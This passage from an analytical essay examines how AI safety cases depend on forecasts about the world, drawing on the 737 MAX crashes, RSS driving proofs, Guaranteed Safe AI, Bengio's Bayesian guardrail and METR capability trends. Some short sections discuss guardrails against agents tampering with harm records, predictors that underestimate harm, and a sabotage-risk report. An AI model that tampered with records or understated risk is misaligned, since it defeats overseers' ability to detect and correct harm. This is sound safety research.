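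Retraining can fail to converge if any one of these conditions is missing. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half and 1 whenever it predicts less. No stable model exists, so retraining alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one.

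A stable model can still be unsafe. The bank's prediction of 8% is accurate, but its effect on borrowers doubles the number who default. A stable model can also have a high error. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, a stable model is close to the best one when people respond only weakly to its predictions, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest expected loss.

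The theory also assumes that the same model, deployed at two different times, produces the same data. This may be roughly true with borrowers, but it probably isn't with attackers, because they learn from each other. Safeguards that held in spring may face better attacks in autumn. A developer who repairs each weakness as it appears is doing something like retraining, but can't use the theorem to argue that the attacks will stabilize.

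### The Boeing 737 MAX

Operators are easier to forecast than attackers because they usually want the system to work, but a safety argument can still badly mispredict what they will do. Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and in some conditions they pushed the nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again after five seconds.

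Boeing had to classify the hazard of MCAS activating by mistake. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the company assumed that pilots would readily recognise the resulting movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately relieve the force on the control column and follow memorised emergency procedures. Boeing therefore classed the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", and this class determined how strict the safety requirements were.

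Boeing checked the classification with pilots in a simulator. The engineers made the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it, and the pilots could see the trim wheel turning, feel the heavier controls and notice the nose dropping. But the engineers did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause this movement. In a real aircraft, the same sensor would also set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, as well as the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. In the three-step form, Boeing tested pilots under P, a moving stabiliser with few distractions, but the airlines' pilots faced Q, the same movement among several alarms.

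On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew countered it each time until their last few corrections fell short. All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019 a similar fault led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing all 157 people on board. That crew apparently did use the switches that cut off the electric trim, but the aircraft was still out of balance. The recorded data suggest the crew later turned the trim back on, and MCAS acted again.

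A different Lion Air crew had met the same fault on the first aircraft's previous flight. They switched off the electric trim, turned it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again, then landed safely. One crew's response did not predict another's, even with the same fault in the same aircraft. The NTSB found that the responses on all three flights differed and that none matched Boeing's assumptions. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. Its seven recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) included that manufacturers reassess such assumptions, accounting for all possible alerts, and that the FAA develop methods to validate them.

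Boeing had seen evidence against its forecast years earlier. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes simulator sessions in 2012 in which one test pilot, with help from a colleague, reacted in about four seconds, the time Boeing assumed. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". A Boeing engineer asked whether to classify the hazard as catastrophic, on the assumption that not all pilots would recognise it quickly enough. Two sessions can't establish how often pilots are slow, but they showed that four seconds was not a safe upper limit. Boeing mentioned the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 but apparently never told the FAA.

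FAA guidance allowed Boeing's assumptions, so a compliance check would not have exposed them. An international panel quoted by the House Transportation Committee could find no studies to support the FAA's figures for pilot reaction time. Pilots also had little chance to prepare, since most did not know that MCAS existed (House Transportation Committee, 2020). Lucas concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". Boeing could have told pilots about MCAS, but a developer can hardly take attackers into its confidence.

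Under the U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements*, manufacturers of new airliners must base pilot response times on realistic assumptions, supported by test data, analysis or another technical method, but only after the FAA has issued the related regulations. A neighbouring section gives operators three years from the certification of the 737 MAX 10 to fit approved safety improvements to every MAX they fly. The FAA certified that aircraft in October 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*), so the deadline falls more than ten years after the second MAX crash.

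### Harm that cannot be undone

Clymer and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than no model. They concede that their model is a toy with highly uncertain inputs, and they suggest choosing those inputs conservatively, though too much caution would cause false alarms and burden companies needlessly. This defence is reasonable, because a reviewer who doubts the figure of two persistent attackers can replace it with ten and see whether the conclusion changes. The reviewer cannot do that if the developer says only that misuse is unlikely. Correcting errors quickly then limits the harm from any that remain.

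How well correction works depends on the harm. If a chatbot gives customers wrong advice about refunds for a month, the company can find the mistake in its complaints and repay the customers. A late correction costs more than an early one, but it still repairs most of the damage. For harm that nobody can repair, the developer has to notice the problem and fix it before the first serious case:

time to notice + time to correct < time to first harm.

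The first correction to the 737 MAX came nine days after the Lion Air crash, when the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the effects of a faulty sensor and told pilots to switch off the electric trim and leave it off. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* (2020) reports that Boeing and the FAA agreed the software, MCAS, needed changing, but judged the risk too low to require anything more in the meantime. The directive depended on a forecast that pilots would follow its instructions in time. In January 2019 an FAA office began to review MCAS, and its draft suggested that the assumptions about pilots' reaction time were faulty. Managers were still reviewing the draft when the second aircraft crashed, four months after the directive.

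Developers of AI systems may get even less warning. In the invented example, attackers are expected to succeed about once in 125 years if two of them persist and once in 25 years if ten do. The chance of a year without a success is about 99% in the first case and 96% in the second, so such a year hardly helps the developer tell the two cases apart. Restricting access may also come too late, because the developer can't take back what the assistant has already told someone. Clymer and colleagues leave harms that happen too quickly for correction as an open problem.

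A developer needs a margin for error against such harms before release. In the example, the assistant would stay within the $10 million limit with ten persistent attackers if its safeguards took up ten months of their time instead of eight. If the assistant itself had attracted the extra eight people, the safeguards would have to take up nearly eleven months.

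## Safety proofs that rest on a model of the world

A proof can cover every situation that its assumptions allow, including rare ones that no test would reach. The assumptions contain the forecast premise, because they describe how the world outside the system will behave. For one car following another, a single formula can express these assumptions.

### A safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of mathematical rules for driverless cars called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They wanted a proof because they considered statistical testing infeasible. To show that a car causes at most one death in a billion hours, its developer would have to drive it about 30 billion miles, and start again after every change to the software. They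 also distrusted simulators, for a reason close to the Lucas critique. A simulator may accurately predict one driving program's accident rate, but a new program may occasionally do something odd that confuses human drivers, and the simulator may not reproduce their confusion.

No program can guarantee that a car will never crash, since a car with others on all sides can't escape if one of them swerves into it. RSS aims instead for a car that never causes an accident. One of its rules is not to hit anyone from behind. The safe distance follows from the worst case that the assumptions allow:

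1. The front car, travelling at speed v₁, brakes as hard as the rule assumes possible, at a rate B. It stops after v₁²/(2B).
2. The rear car, travelling at v₂, takes a time ρ to react. In the worst case it accelerates at a rate a throughout that time, so it covers v₂ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v₂ + aρ.
3. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b, and stops after at most another (v₂ + aρ)²/(2b).
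4. The gap must be at least the rear car's total distance minus the front car's:

d = v₂ρ + ½aρ² + (v₂ + aρ)²/(2b) − v₁²/(2B).

Comparing the stopping points is enough when B is larger than b, because once the two cars are moving at the same speed, the front car is slower from then on and the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The rear car reacts in half a second, may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². It needs about 135.4 metres to stop (15 + 0.25 + 120.1).

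| Hardest braking by the car ahead | Its stopping distance | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 56.3 m | 79.1 m |
| 10 m/s² | 45.0 m | 90.4 m |
| Stops dead | 0 m | 135.4 m |

Whenever the gap to the car in front becomes unsafe, the rear car must start braking within its reaction time and keep braking until it stops or the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, as long as the front car never reverses and never brakes harder than B.

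If the rear car leaves a gap of 79.1 metres and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the gap is 11.3 metres too short in the worst case, and the rear car hits the front car at about 34 km/h. But the other assumptions are cautious and can make up for this error. A rear car that holds its speed while reacting and then brakes at 5 m/s² would stop with 19 metres to spare.

A developer could avoid forecasting the front car's brakes by assuming that the car might stop dead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because it would not allow a normal flow of traffic. If every car were five metres long, a lane could carry about 1,280 cars an hour at this speed with gaps of 79.1 metres, and about 770 with gaps of 135.4 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values, since a higher B makes the proof apply more often but the car less useful.

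The rear car's own brakes matter even more. If a wet road reduces its braking from 4 to 3 m/s² while the car ahead still brakes at 8, the safe gap rises from 79 to 119 metres. RSS allows different values for rain, ice and snow, but then the car has to identify the surface correctly.

### Writing the assumptions down

IEEE, an engineering association, issued a standard on such assumptions in April 2022. IEEE 2846 lists the minimum that a safety model for automated driving must assume about other road users. It covers behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", which IEEE (2022) defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

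The standard covers common situations, such as following another vehicle, meeting a pedestrian at a crossing, or approaching a junction where a parked bus blocks the view. For each one, it lists the quantities that need a limit. For instance, a car following another vehicle must assume a maximum braking rate for the vehicle ahead, and a car near a crossing must assume a maximum walking or running speed for pedestrians.

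The standard leaves others to choose the numerical limits. IEEE (2024) later published a recommended practice for choosing and validating them, and Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) estimated limits from driving data. Regulators had set very few by January 2022. IEEE's overview from that month mentions a German rule that lets an automated car assume vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². A car designed to that limit would need the 90-metre gap in the example.

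Even with good data, someone still has to choose which pedestrian speed to assume. IEEE's review of published measurements includes an average of 1.5 m/s for pedestrians at one kind of crossing and a maximum of 12.4 m/s for someone running across a junction, about as fast as the best sprinters. A person six metres from a car's path would reach it in four seconds at the lower speed and about half a second at the higher one. A car that allowed for the higher speed everywhere would have to drive very slowly past every bus stop.

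IEEE's working group states that errors of perception and prediction are outside the standard's scope, and that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A car can use the right value for maximum braking and still crash because it misestimates the distance to the car ahead. The standard's narrower contribution is to make developers consider limits that a reviewer can compare with data. The Ariane 5 engineers had no such limit for horizontal speed.

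### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose building AI systems in general on this pattern. Dalrymple then worked at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), whose Safeguarded AI programme set out to develop the idea. A guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI itself:

- a world model, which predicts what will happen in the environment after a given action;
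- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which outcomes are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof or a numerical bound showing that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

In the driving example, the world model consists of the laws of motion and the limits on acceleration and braking. The specification is that the rear car never hits the front one, and the induction proof serves as the verifier.

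The size of the world model depends on the task. For translating a program from one language to another, the model needs to cover little more than the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. A system that diagnoses patients needs a model of the human body and the surroundings that affect it. In each case, Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where feasible, it should allow for more possibilities than can occur.

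They rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions are implicit in the training data and the code. |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested by whether it gives enough credence to models that people have made |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
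| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world. |

One system can combine several levels, such as a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker model of the people around it. Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers, whose environment is known or controllable. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that writing a model by hand may be impossible for systems that deal with human users or the world economy, and that developers would then have to use machine learning to build it. Physics alone would not be enough for a world model. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws.

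*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that a planner tends to favour actions whose outcomes its learned model predicts too optimistically. An accuracy score can hide this weakness. Suppose a model judges 999 of 1,000 possible plans correctly but rates one dangerous plan as the best. The model is 99.9% accurate, yet the planner will choose the dangerous plan every time. In terms of the ratio limit, the dangerous plan is 1,000 times as common among the chosen plans as among the tested ones, and the system itself caused this shift.

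Dalrymple and colleagues also rank verifiers, from ad hoc testing at the bottom up to proofs short enough for people to read. They expect AI to do much of the proof writing, which would make verification easier. But a better proof doesn't make a system safer if the world model is inaccurate.

### The model and the world

A certificate of this kind covers only the model, so if real drivers or patients behave in ways the model leaves out, the system can still cause harm even though the proof is correct. Critics can also object that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough, and Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies.

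They first point out that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose developers have reason to believe that the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. If they prove that the system is safe for n steps according to the model, it will be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

This improves on ignoring the problem, but ε has to be tiny. A system that takes one step a second takes about 31.5 million steps in a year. The guaranteed probability for the year is about 97% if ε is one in a billion, but only about 4% if ε is one in ten million. The proof provides no evidence about ε. By the rule of three, the developers would need about three billion steps without a modelling error to support an ε of one in a billion, and the future would have to resemble the period in which they collected those steps.

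The second reply is that an accurate enough world model must be possible, because the most worrying AI systems would predict the world well enough to carry out complicated plans reliably. This doesn't quite follow, because a system can do great damage with one plan that works, whereas a verifier has to bound the outcome of every plan the system might choose. The accurate model might also exist only inside a neural network that nobody can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate. The argument also doesn't cover systems that cause harm by accident because they predict badly.

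Finally, they argue that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is the most convincing of the three replies, provided that people can read the model. The assumptions in a Level 1 simulator are as hidden as those in a test set. Safety arguments also differ in how much they assume. An inability argument, for instance, needs no detailed model of the system's users.

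Dalrymple and colleagues do not expect the assumptions to hold all the time. In their example of an automated car, monitors check during the trip whether the assumptions still hold, and hand control to a backup system when they don't. The backup has to meet a less ambitious specification, and its proof makes weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

For people, they suggest a world model that lists a set of possible behaviours without saying how likely each one is. The verifier must then show that the system is safe for every behaviour in the set. RSS already works this way, since it allows for any braking up to B and does not estimate how often drivers brake hard. (Such a set is one kind of ambiguity set.)

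### Keeping every plausible hypothesis

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts from a learner that does not know which model of the world is right. The learner has a list of hypotheses, each of which gives probabilities for everything the learner might observe. Each hypothesis starts with a prior weight. After data arrive, Bayes' rule gives it a posterior weight, proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to the data.

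The learner acts as a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI system proposes and can reject it. Suppose a coding agent wants to delete an old folder, and the guardrail is meant to reject any action with more than a 5% chance of harm (the numbers are invented):

| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| No program reads the folder | 90% | 0% |
| A backup program reads it | 9.9% | 2% |
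| The payroll program reads it once a year | 0.1% | 90% |

The weighted average is about 0.3%, so a guardrail that used it would allow the deletion, which would be a bad mistake if the third hypothesis is true.

Bengio and colleagues use the most pessimistic plausible hypothesis instead. They rank the hypotheses by posterior weight and choose a cut-off α. A hypothesis is kept if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. The guardrail rejects an action if any remaining hypothesis predicts too much harm. With α at 0.01, only the first two hypotheses remain, and the agent may delete the folder. Lowering α to 0.0005 keeps the third too, so the guardrail rejects the deletion.

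Proposition 4.5 of the paper gives the condition under which this is safe. Let δ be the probability of failure that the developer will accept. If

α < δ · (prior weight of the true hypothesis),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm is never higher than the highest chance predicted by a hypothesis that stays in. This holds at every point in time and for every action the guardrail considers.

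The proof relies on the fact that when the data come from the true hypothesis, the odds against it do not rise on average, although a false hypothesis can fit the data better for a while by luck. The inverse of the true hypothesis's posterior weight therefore does not rise on average either, and the chance that this inverse ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true hypothesis always keeps at least a fraction δ of its prior weight. That is more than α, and since all the weights add up to 1, the true hypothesis always stays in.

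Unlike the basic conformal guarantee, this guarantee does not require past and future cases to be exchangeable. A hypothesis can describe a world that changes, such as one in which the payroll program starts reading the folder next year. The developer has to forecast which hypotheses belong on the list.

The cut-off has to be low even for a short list. Each of 1,024 equally likely hypotheses has a prior weight of about 0.00098. If δ is 5%, the cut-off, α, must be below about 0.00005, so a hypothesis can stay in with only about one part in 20,000 of the total weight. Doubling the number of hypotheses halves the maximum cut-off.

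The guarantee also depends on what the learner's records of harm measure. One hypothesis might predict when harm occurs and another when someone records it. The two agree while the recording works, so the data can't separate them. If the recording fails, the data will start to favour the hypothesis that predicts the records, which is the wrong one. Bengio and colleagues note that a low enough cut-off will very probably keep both hypotheses until then. The guardrail could therefore reject a first attempt to tamper with the records, if tampering counts as harm under the true hypothesis.

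### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a small game, a version of the multi-armed bandit (named after slot machines). A player chooses among ten arms up to 25 times, and each arm gives a random reward around its own average. Each of ten features is either present or absent in each arm, and an arm's average reward is the number of its features that count. The player knows which features each arm has but not which features count. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possibilities, all equally likely at the start.

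If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends. The arms that give the highest rewards are therefore also the most dangerous, just as a company's most profitable option may be its riskiest.

The researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected very few actions and explosions were frequent. More risk brought more reward up to a point, after which the games ended too early for the player to benefit. At intermediate values of α, the method performed much like a guardrail that uses the weighted average, sometimes with less reward and more explosions, and sometimes with more reward and fewer explosions.

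The theorem gives assurance only for small, cautious values of α. When α is about 0.001 or more, it gives none, even to a developer who would accept almost any probability of failure. In practice, the predicted limit on harm held more often than the theorem requires, but at high values of α the guardrail usually underestimated the harm from actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. Its overestimates were mostly for safer actions, where they matter less.

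Limiting the risk of each action also does not keep the risk low over the whole game. One guardrail in the experiment used the true probability of an explosion and rejected any action above 10%. It still allowed many explosions, because 25 actions at 10% each would give a 93% chance of at least one.

The game shows the downside of being as cautious as the theorem requires. It can't show what happens when the guardrail's list of hypotheses leaves out the true one, because the researchers drew the truth from the same 1,024 hypotheses.

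### When the truth is not on the list

Realizability is the assumption that the true process is among the hypotheses a learner considers. Bengio and colleagues state that their bounds depend on it. If the true hypothesis has a prior weight of zero, α would have to be below zero, which is impossible, so Proposition 4.5 gives no guarantee for any cut-off. More data cannot help, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior weight, so a weight of zero stays zero.

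The learner may become confident all the same. Suppose a delivery robot drops 3% of its loads, and the guardrail should stop it if the rate is above 2%. The guardrail considers only two hypotheses, a rate of 1% and a rate of 10%, with equal prior weights. After 1,000 deliveries with 30 dropped loads, the odds in favour of 1% are

(0.01/0.10)³⁰ · (0.99/0.90)⁹⁷⁰,

or about 14 billion to one. With δ at 5%, any cut-off below 0.025 would meet the theorem's condition if one of the two hypotheses were true. At a cut-off of 0.01, the guardrail drops the 10% hypothesis and lets the robot continue, although the real rate is above the limit. At the start it would have stopped the robot, because both hypotheses were still plausible. The data have made it less safe.

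Theory predicts this. When the observations are independent draws from one distribution and none of the hypotheses matches it, the posterior weight moves to the hypotheses with the smallest relative entropy to the true distribution, the ones that predict the data best on average. In the example, 1% is closer to 3% in this sense than 10% is. But the closest hypothesis may be wrong about the one quantity that matters for safety.

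A developer can make the list longer. The most general version includes every computer program that could generate the data and gives shorter programs more weight. If a program of k bits gets a prior weight of 2⁻ᵏ and the true program is 100 bits long, then with δ at 5% the cut-off must be below about 4 × 10⁻³². A cut-off that low would keep so many pessimistic hypotheses that the guardrail would probably reject nearly everything. A program that truly described a real deployment would surely be far longer than 100 bits.

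Another approach is to use hypotheses that describe only part of the world, which Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem. They compare it to how people consider a dangerous decision by imagining partial stories about what could go wrong. If someone could derive bounds from such partial explanations, the learner might no longer need a single hypothesis that models the whole world correctly.

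Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy helped to develop, formalizes a related idea. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the learner plans for the worst distribution in the set. The true distribution only has to belong to one of the sets. In the robot example, one hypothesis might be that the rate is between 1% and 5%, and another that it is between 5% and 15%. The true rate of 3% is in the first range, whose worst case is 5%, so a guardrail with a 2% limit would stop the robot.

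This weakens realizability but does not remove it. If the robot dropped 20% of its loads, neither set would contain the truth. Wider sets would include more possible worlds, but the guardrail would also reject more safe actions. For example, it would stop a robot with a true rate of 1.5%, which is within the limit. As with B in the driving formula, someone has to choose how wide to make a set with incomplete knowledge of what is coming.

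### Can training produce an honest predictor?

Nobody can calculate these posterior weights exactly for a realistic list of hypotheses. A developer would have to train a neural network to estimate them, and the network might systematically underestimate harm. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses this danger and describes a design called Scientist AI, whose central part is a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true.

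Two features of the training are meant to keep the predictor honest. Most of its data have the form "this person wrote X" instead of "X", so the predictor treats what people write as evidence to explain, not as something to imitate. Training also never rewards it for what happens after someone uses its predictions, so it would have no direct incentive to influence the world.

The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor anyway:

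probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C · R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error, before training has favoured any of them. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. These figures are invented, and the paper measures neither quantity. It argues that R is small because the harms it considers require many coordinated underestimates, which random errors would hardly ever produce, and that C is probably small because no part of the training rewards dangerous behaviour. Some of the design is also specified only as requirements. For example, the paper does not provide a finished algorithm for rewriting the data.

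The design also deals with predictions that change their own outcomes, like the bank's forecast of defaults. The predictor can estimate what would happen if someone published a given prediction. If several predictions would each come true once published, separate software chooses among them using criteria that people can audit.

The important change for the forecast premise is that the theorem measures danger by the Bayesian posterior, the ideal set of beliefs given the training data, rather than by what will really happen. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues say that this turns the problem of generalising from training to deployment into a problem of optimisation, since more computing power brings the predictor closer to the posterior. But they also say that their theorems do not settle whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards. Harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data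 is outside the theorem's scope. For example, an honest predictor trained only on cars that brake at up to 8 m/s² might approve a gap of 80 metres, and this would not count as a failure under the theorem.

The paper still requires realizability, meaning that at least one of the causal models the learner considers is correct. It allows models of any length, written in natural language, mathematics or computer code, which could express every known scientific theory. This makes it more plausible that the correct model has some prior weight, but that weight may be too small to affect a decision until the data favour the model. A developer who wants to use such a predictor to approve a deployment therefore needs separate evidence that the predictor's data cover the hazards the system will meet.

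## Predicting how long the conditions will last

Evidence about a deployment goes out of date as models, tools and attackers change. A safety case therefore needs a validity period, which is how long its writers claim it will hold before they must renew it. They can calculate this period from a safety margin, the gap between the capability they measured and the level they consider dangerous. To do so, they must also predict how fast that margin will shrink.

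### From a margin to a date

The best-known estimate of that speed comes from the evaluator METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models with skilled people on 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. It defines a model's time horizon as how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doubling time was about 3.6 months by November 2026.

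If a developer considers a horizon of H hours dangerous and its best model has a horizon of h hours, then

time left = doubling time · log₂(H / h).

Suppose H is 40 hours and h is 10. The margin is a factor of four, or two doublings, which take 14 months at the older rate and about seven at the newer one. If the developer writes 14 months into the safety case and the horizon actually doubles every 3.6 months, its newest models will pass the danger level about halfway through that period. When the case expires, the horizon of its newest models will be about 148 hours.

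This calculation applies to a safety case that also covers a model's successors. Google DeepMind's case covered successors for four months but set no measurable condition. A single finished model does not improve by itself, but its margin shrinks as people write better prompts and build better tools for it. METR's trend does not give a separate rate for that improvement. Buhl and colleagues allowed for a year of it in their sketch.

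A model inside the margin may already be able to do some of what the developer fears. METR (2026) fits a curve to each model's results, which gives the chance of success on a task of length t as

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With β equal to 1, a model with a 10-hour horizon succeeds at 40-hour tasks 20% of the time. That value is realistic for the models of early 2025. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) puts the gap between what those models could do half the time and what they could do 80% of the time at two doublings, which is what the curve gives when β is 1.

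The 20% is also an average over tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours and always failed on another third. A danger threshold should therefore specify a success rate as well as a length, and the rate should be low if an attacker can retry or if one successful task is enough to cause harm.

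### How far to trust the trend

A later version of the METR paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), extrapolated the trend to a horizon of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. The central estimate for reaching it was mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. According to the paper, this interval leaves out the main sources of uncertainty, which are future changes in the trend and differences between the test tasks and real work. For instance, real tasks are rarely scored automatically and often involve other people or changing conditions.

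The trend then changed. Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach 167 hours in another nine and a half months, around September 2027, which is well outside the interval. The 2025 paper had given early 2027 as a possible date if the faster progress of 2024 and 2025 continued, but expressed little confidence in that trend because it rested on seven models. A developer who copied only the seven-month figure into a safety case would have omitted this warning.

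Errors in measuring today's models can matter as much as errors in the rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. In the 40-hour example, a 10% error in the faster doubling time changes the validity period by about three weeks. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or more than four of the seven months. (The error would matter less if the developer had set the danger level using the same human times, because both would then be wrong in the same direction.)

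Kwa and colleagues point out that their forecast for the next decade would hold even if their measurements were off by a factor of ten. With a seven-month doubling time, an error of that size moves a predicted date by about 23 months, which is tolerable in a ten-year forecast but longer than the 14-month margin.

According to METR's March 2026 analysis, recent horizon estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in both directions, mainly because the results depend on which tasks the test includes. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on the full set of tasks and just over seven on METR's private tasks. METR suspects that the difference reflects the small number of tasks, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public ones. Still, an alert set at ten hours would have gone off on the full set but not on the private tasks.

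The formula also treats every doubling as an equal step. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI well overall, but that the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes.

Critics also doubt that the horizons carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal use. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the faster rate. METR's own results also show a gap. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable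 Tasks*, 2026).

A developer worried about AI taking over research should measure research work directly, because the benchmark may make that danger look closer than it is. The benchmark is probably a better guide to dangers made up of steps a computer can check, such as breaking into a test server.

### Alert levels and test intervals

A developer who tests only now and then needs an alert threshold, a level below the danger threshold that leaves enough time to react. Capabilities keep growing until the next test, while the evaluators work, and while the developer responds. The alert must therefore come early enough to cover all three:

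margin in doublings = (time between tests + time to measure + time to respond) / doubling time.

METR says that one of its evaluations typically takes at least one to two weeks. Suppose that measuring takes half a month and responding takes one month, the period that Clymer and colleagues assumed. With a danger level of 40 hours, the developer would have to set the alert at these levels:

| Time between tests | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
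|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 26 hours | 17 hours |
| 6 months | 19 hours | 9 hours |

If the measured horizon might also be half the true one, the developer has to halve each alert level again. The lowest would then be under five hours, which the best models had reached by the end of 2025. A level this low could cause many false alarms, and a developer who gets used to those may stop responding.

The table is based on smooth growth, but developers release models in jumps. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes one. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after its predecessor, had a horizon of about 12 hours. That is 1.26 doublings in one release, slightly more than the margin used for the 17-hour alert. A developer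 can deal with such jumps by testing each new model before release, regardless of the schedule.

By March, Cotra thought the January forecast was much too conservative. But in November METR reported 27 hours, which is close to that forecast, although the tasks had changed in the meantime. One large jump is therefore weak evidence that the rate has changed, especially when the measurement is this uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings.

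### What developers promise

Some developers now promise to renew their arguments on a schedule. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, has a section on these reports. With a doubling time of seven months, the horizon of the best models grows by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8 between reports. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 1.8 to 3.2, so the same schedule requires a larger margin. The policy also introduced a public roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic says are not "hard commitments".

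A report can be partly out of date when it appears. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's first report on the risk of sabotage by one of its models, Claude Opus 4. The report took about six months and conversations with hundreds of people, and it came out months after the model's release in May 2025. At the newer rate, the best models' horizon triples in six months. The delay did not make the conclusion about Opus 4 wrong. METR, which saw an unredacted version, disagreed on some details but agreed that the report had shown the risk to be very low. Bowman expected later reports to be faster because they could build on this one.

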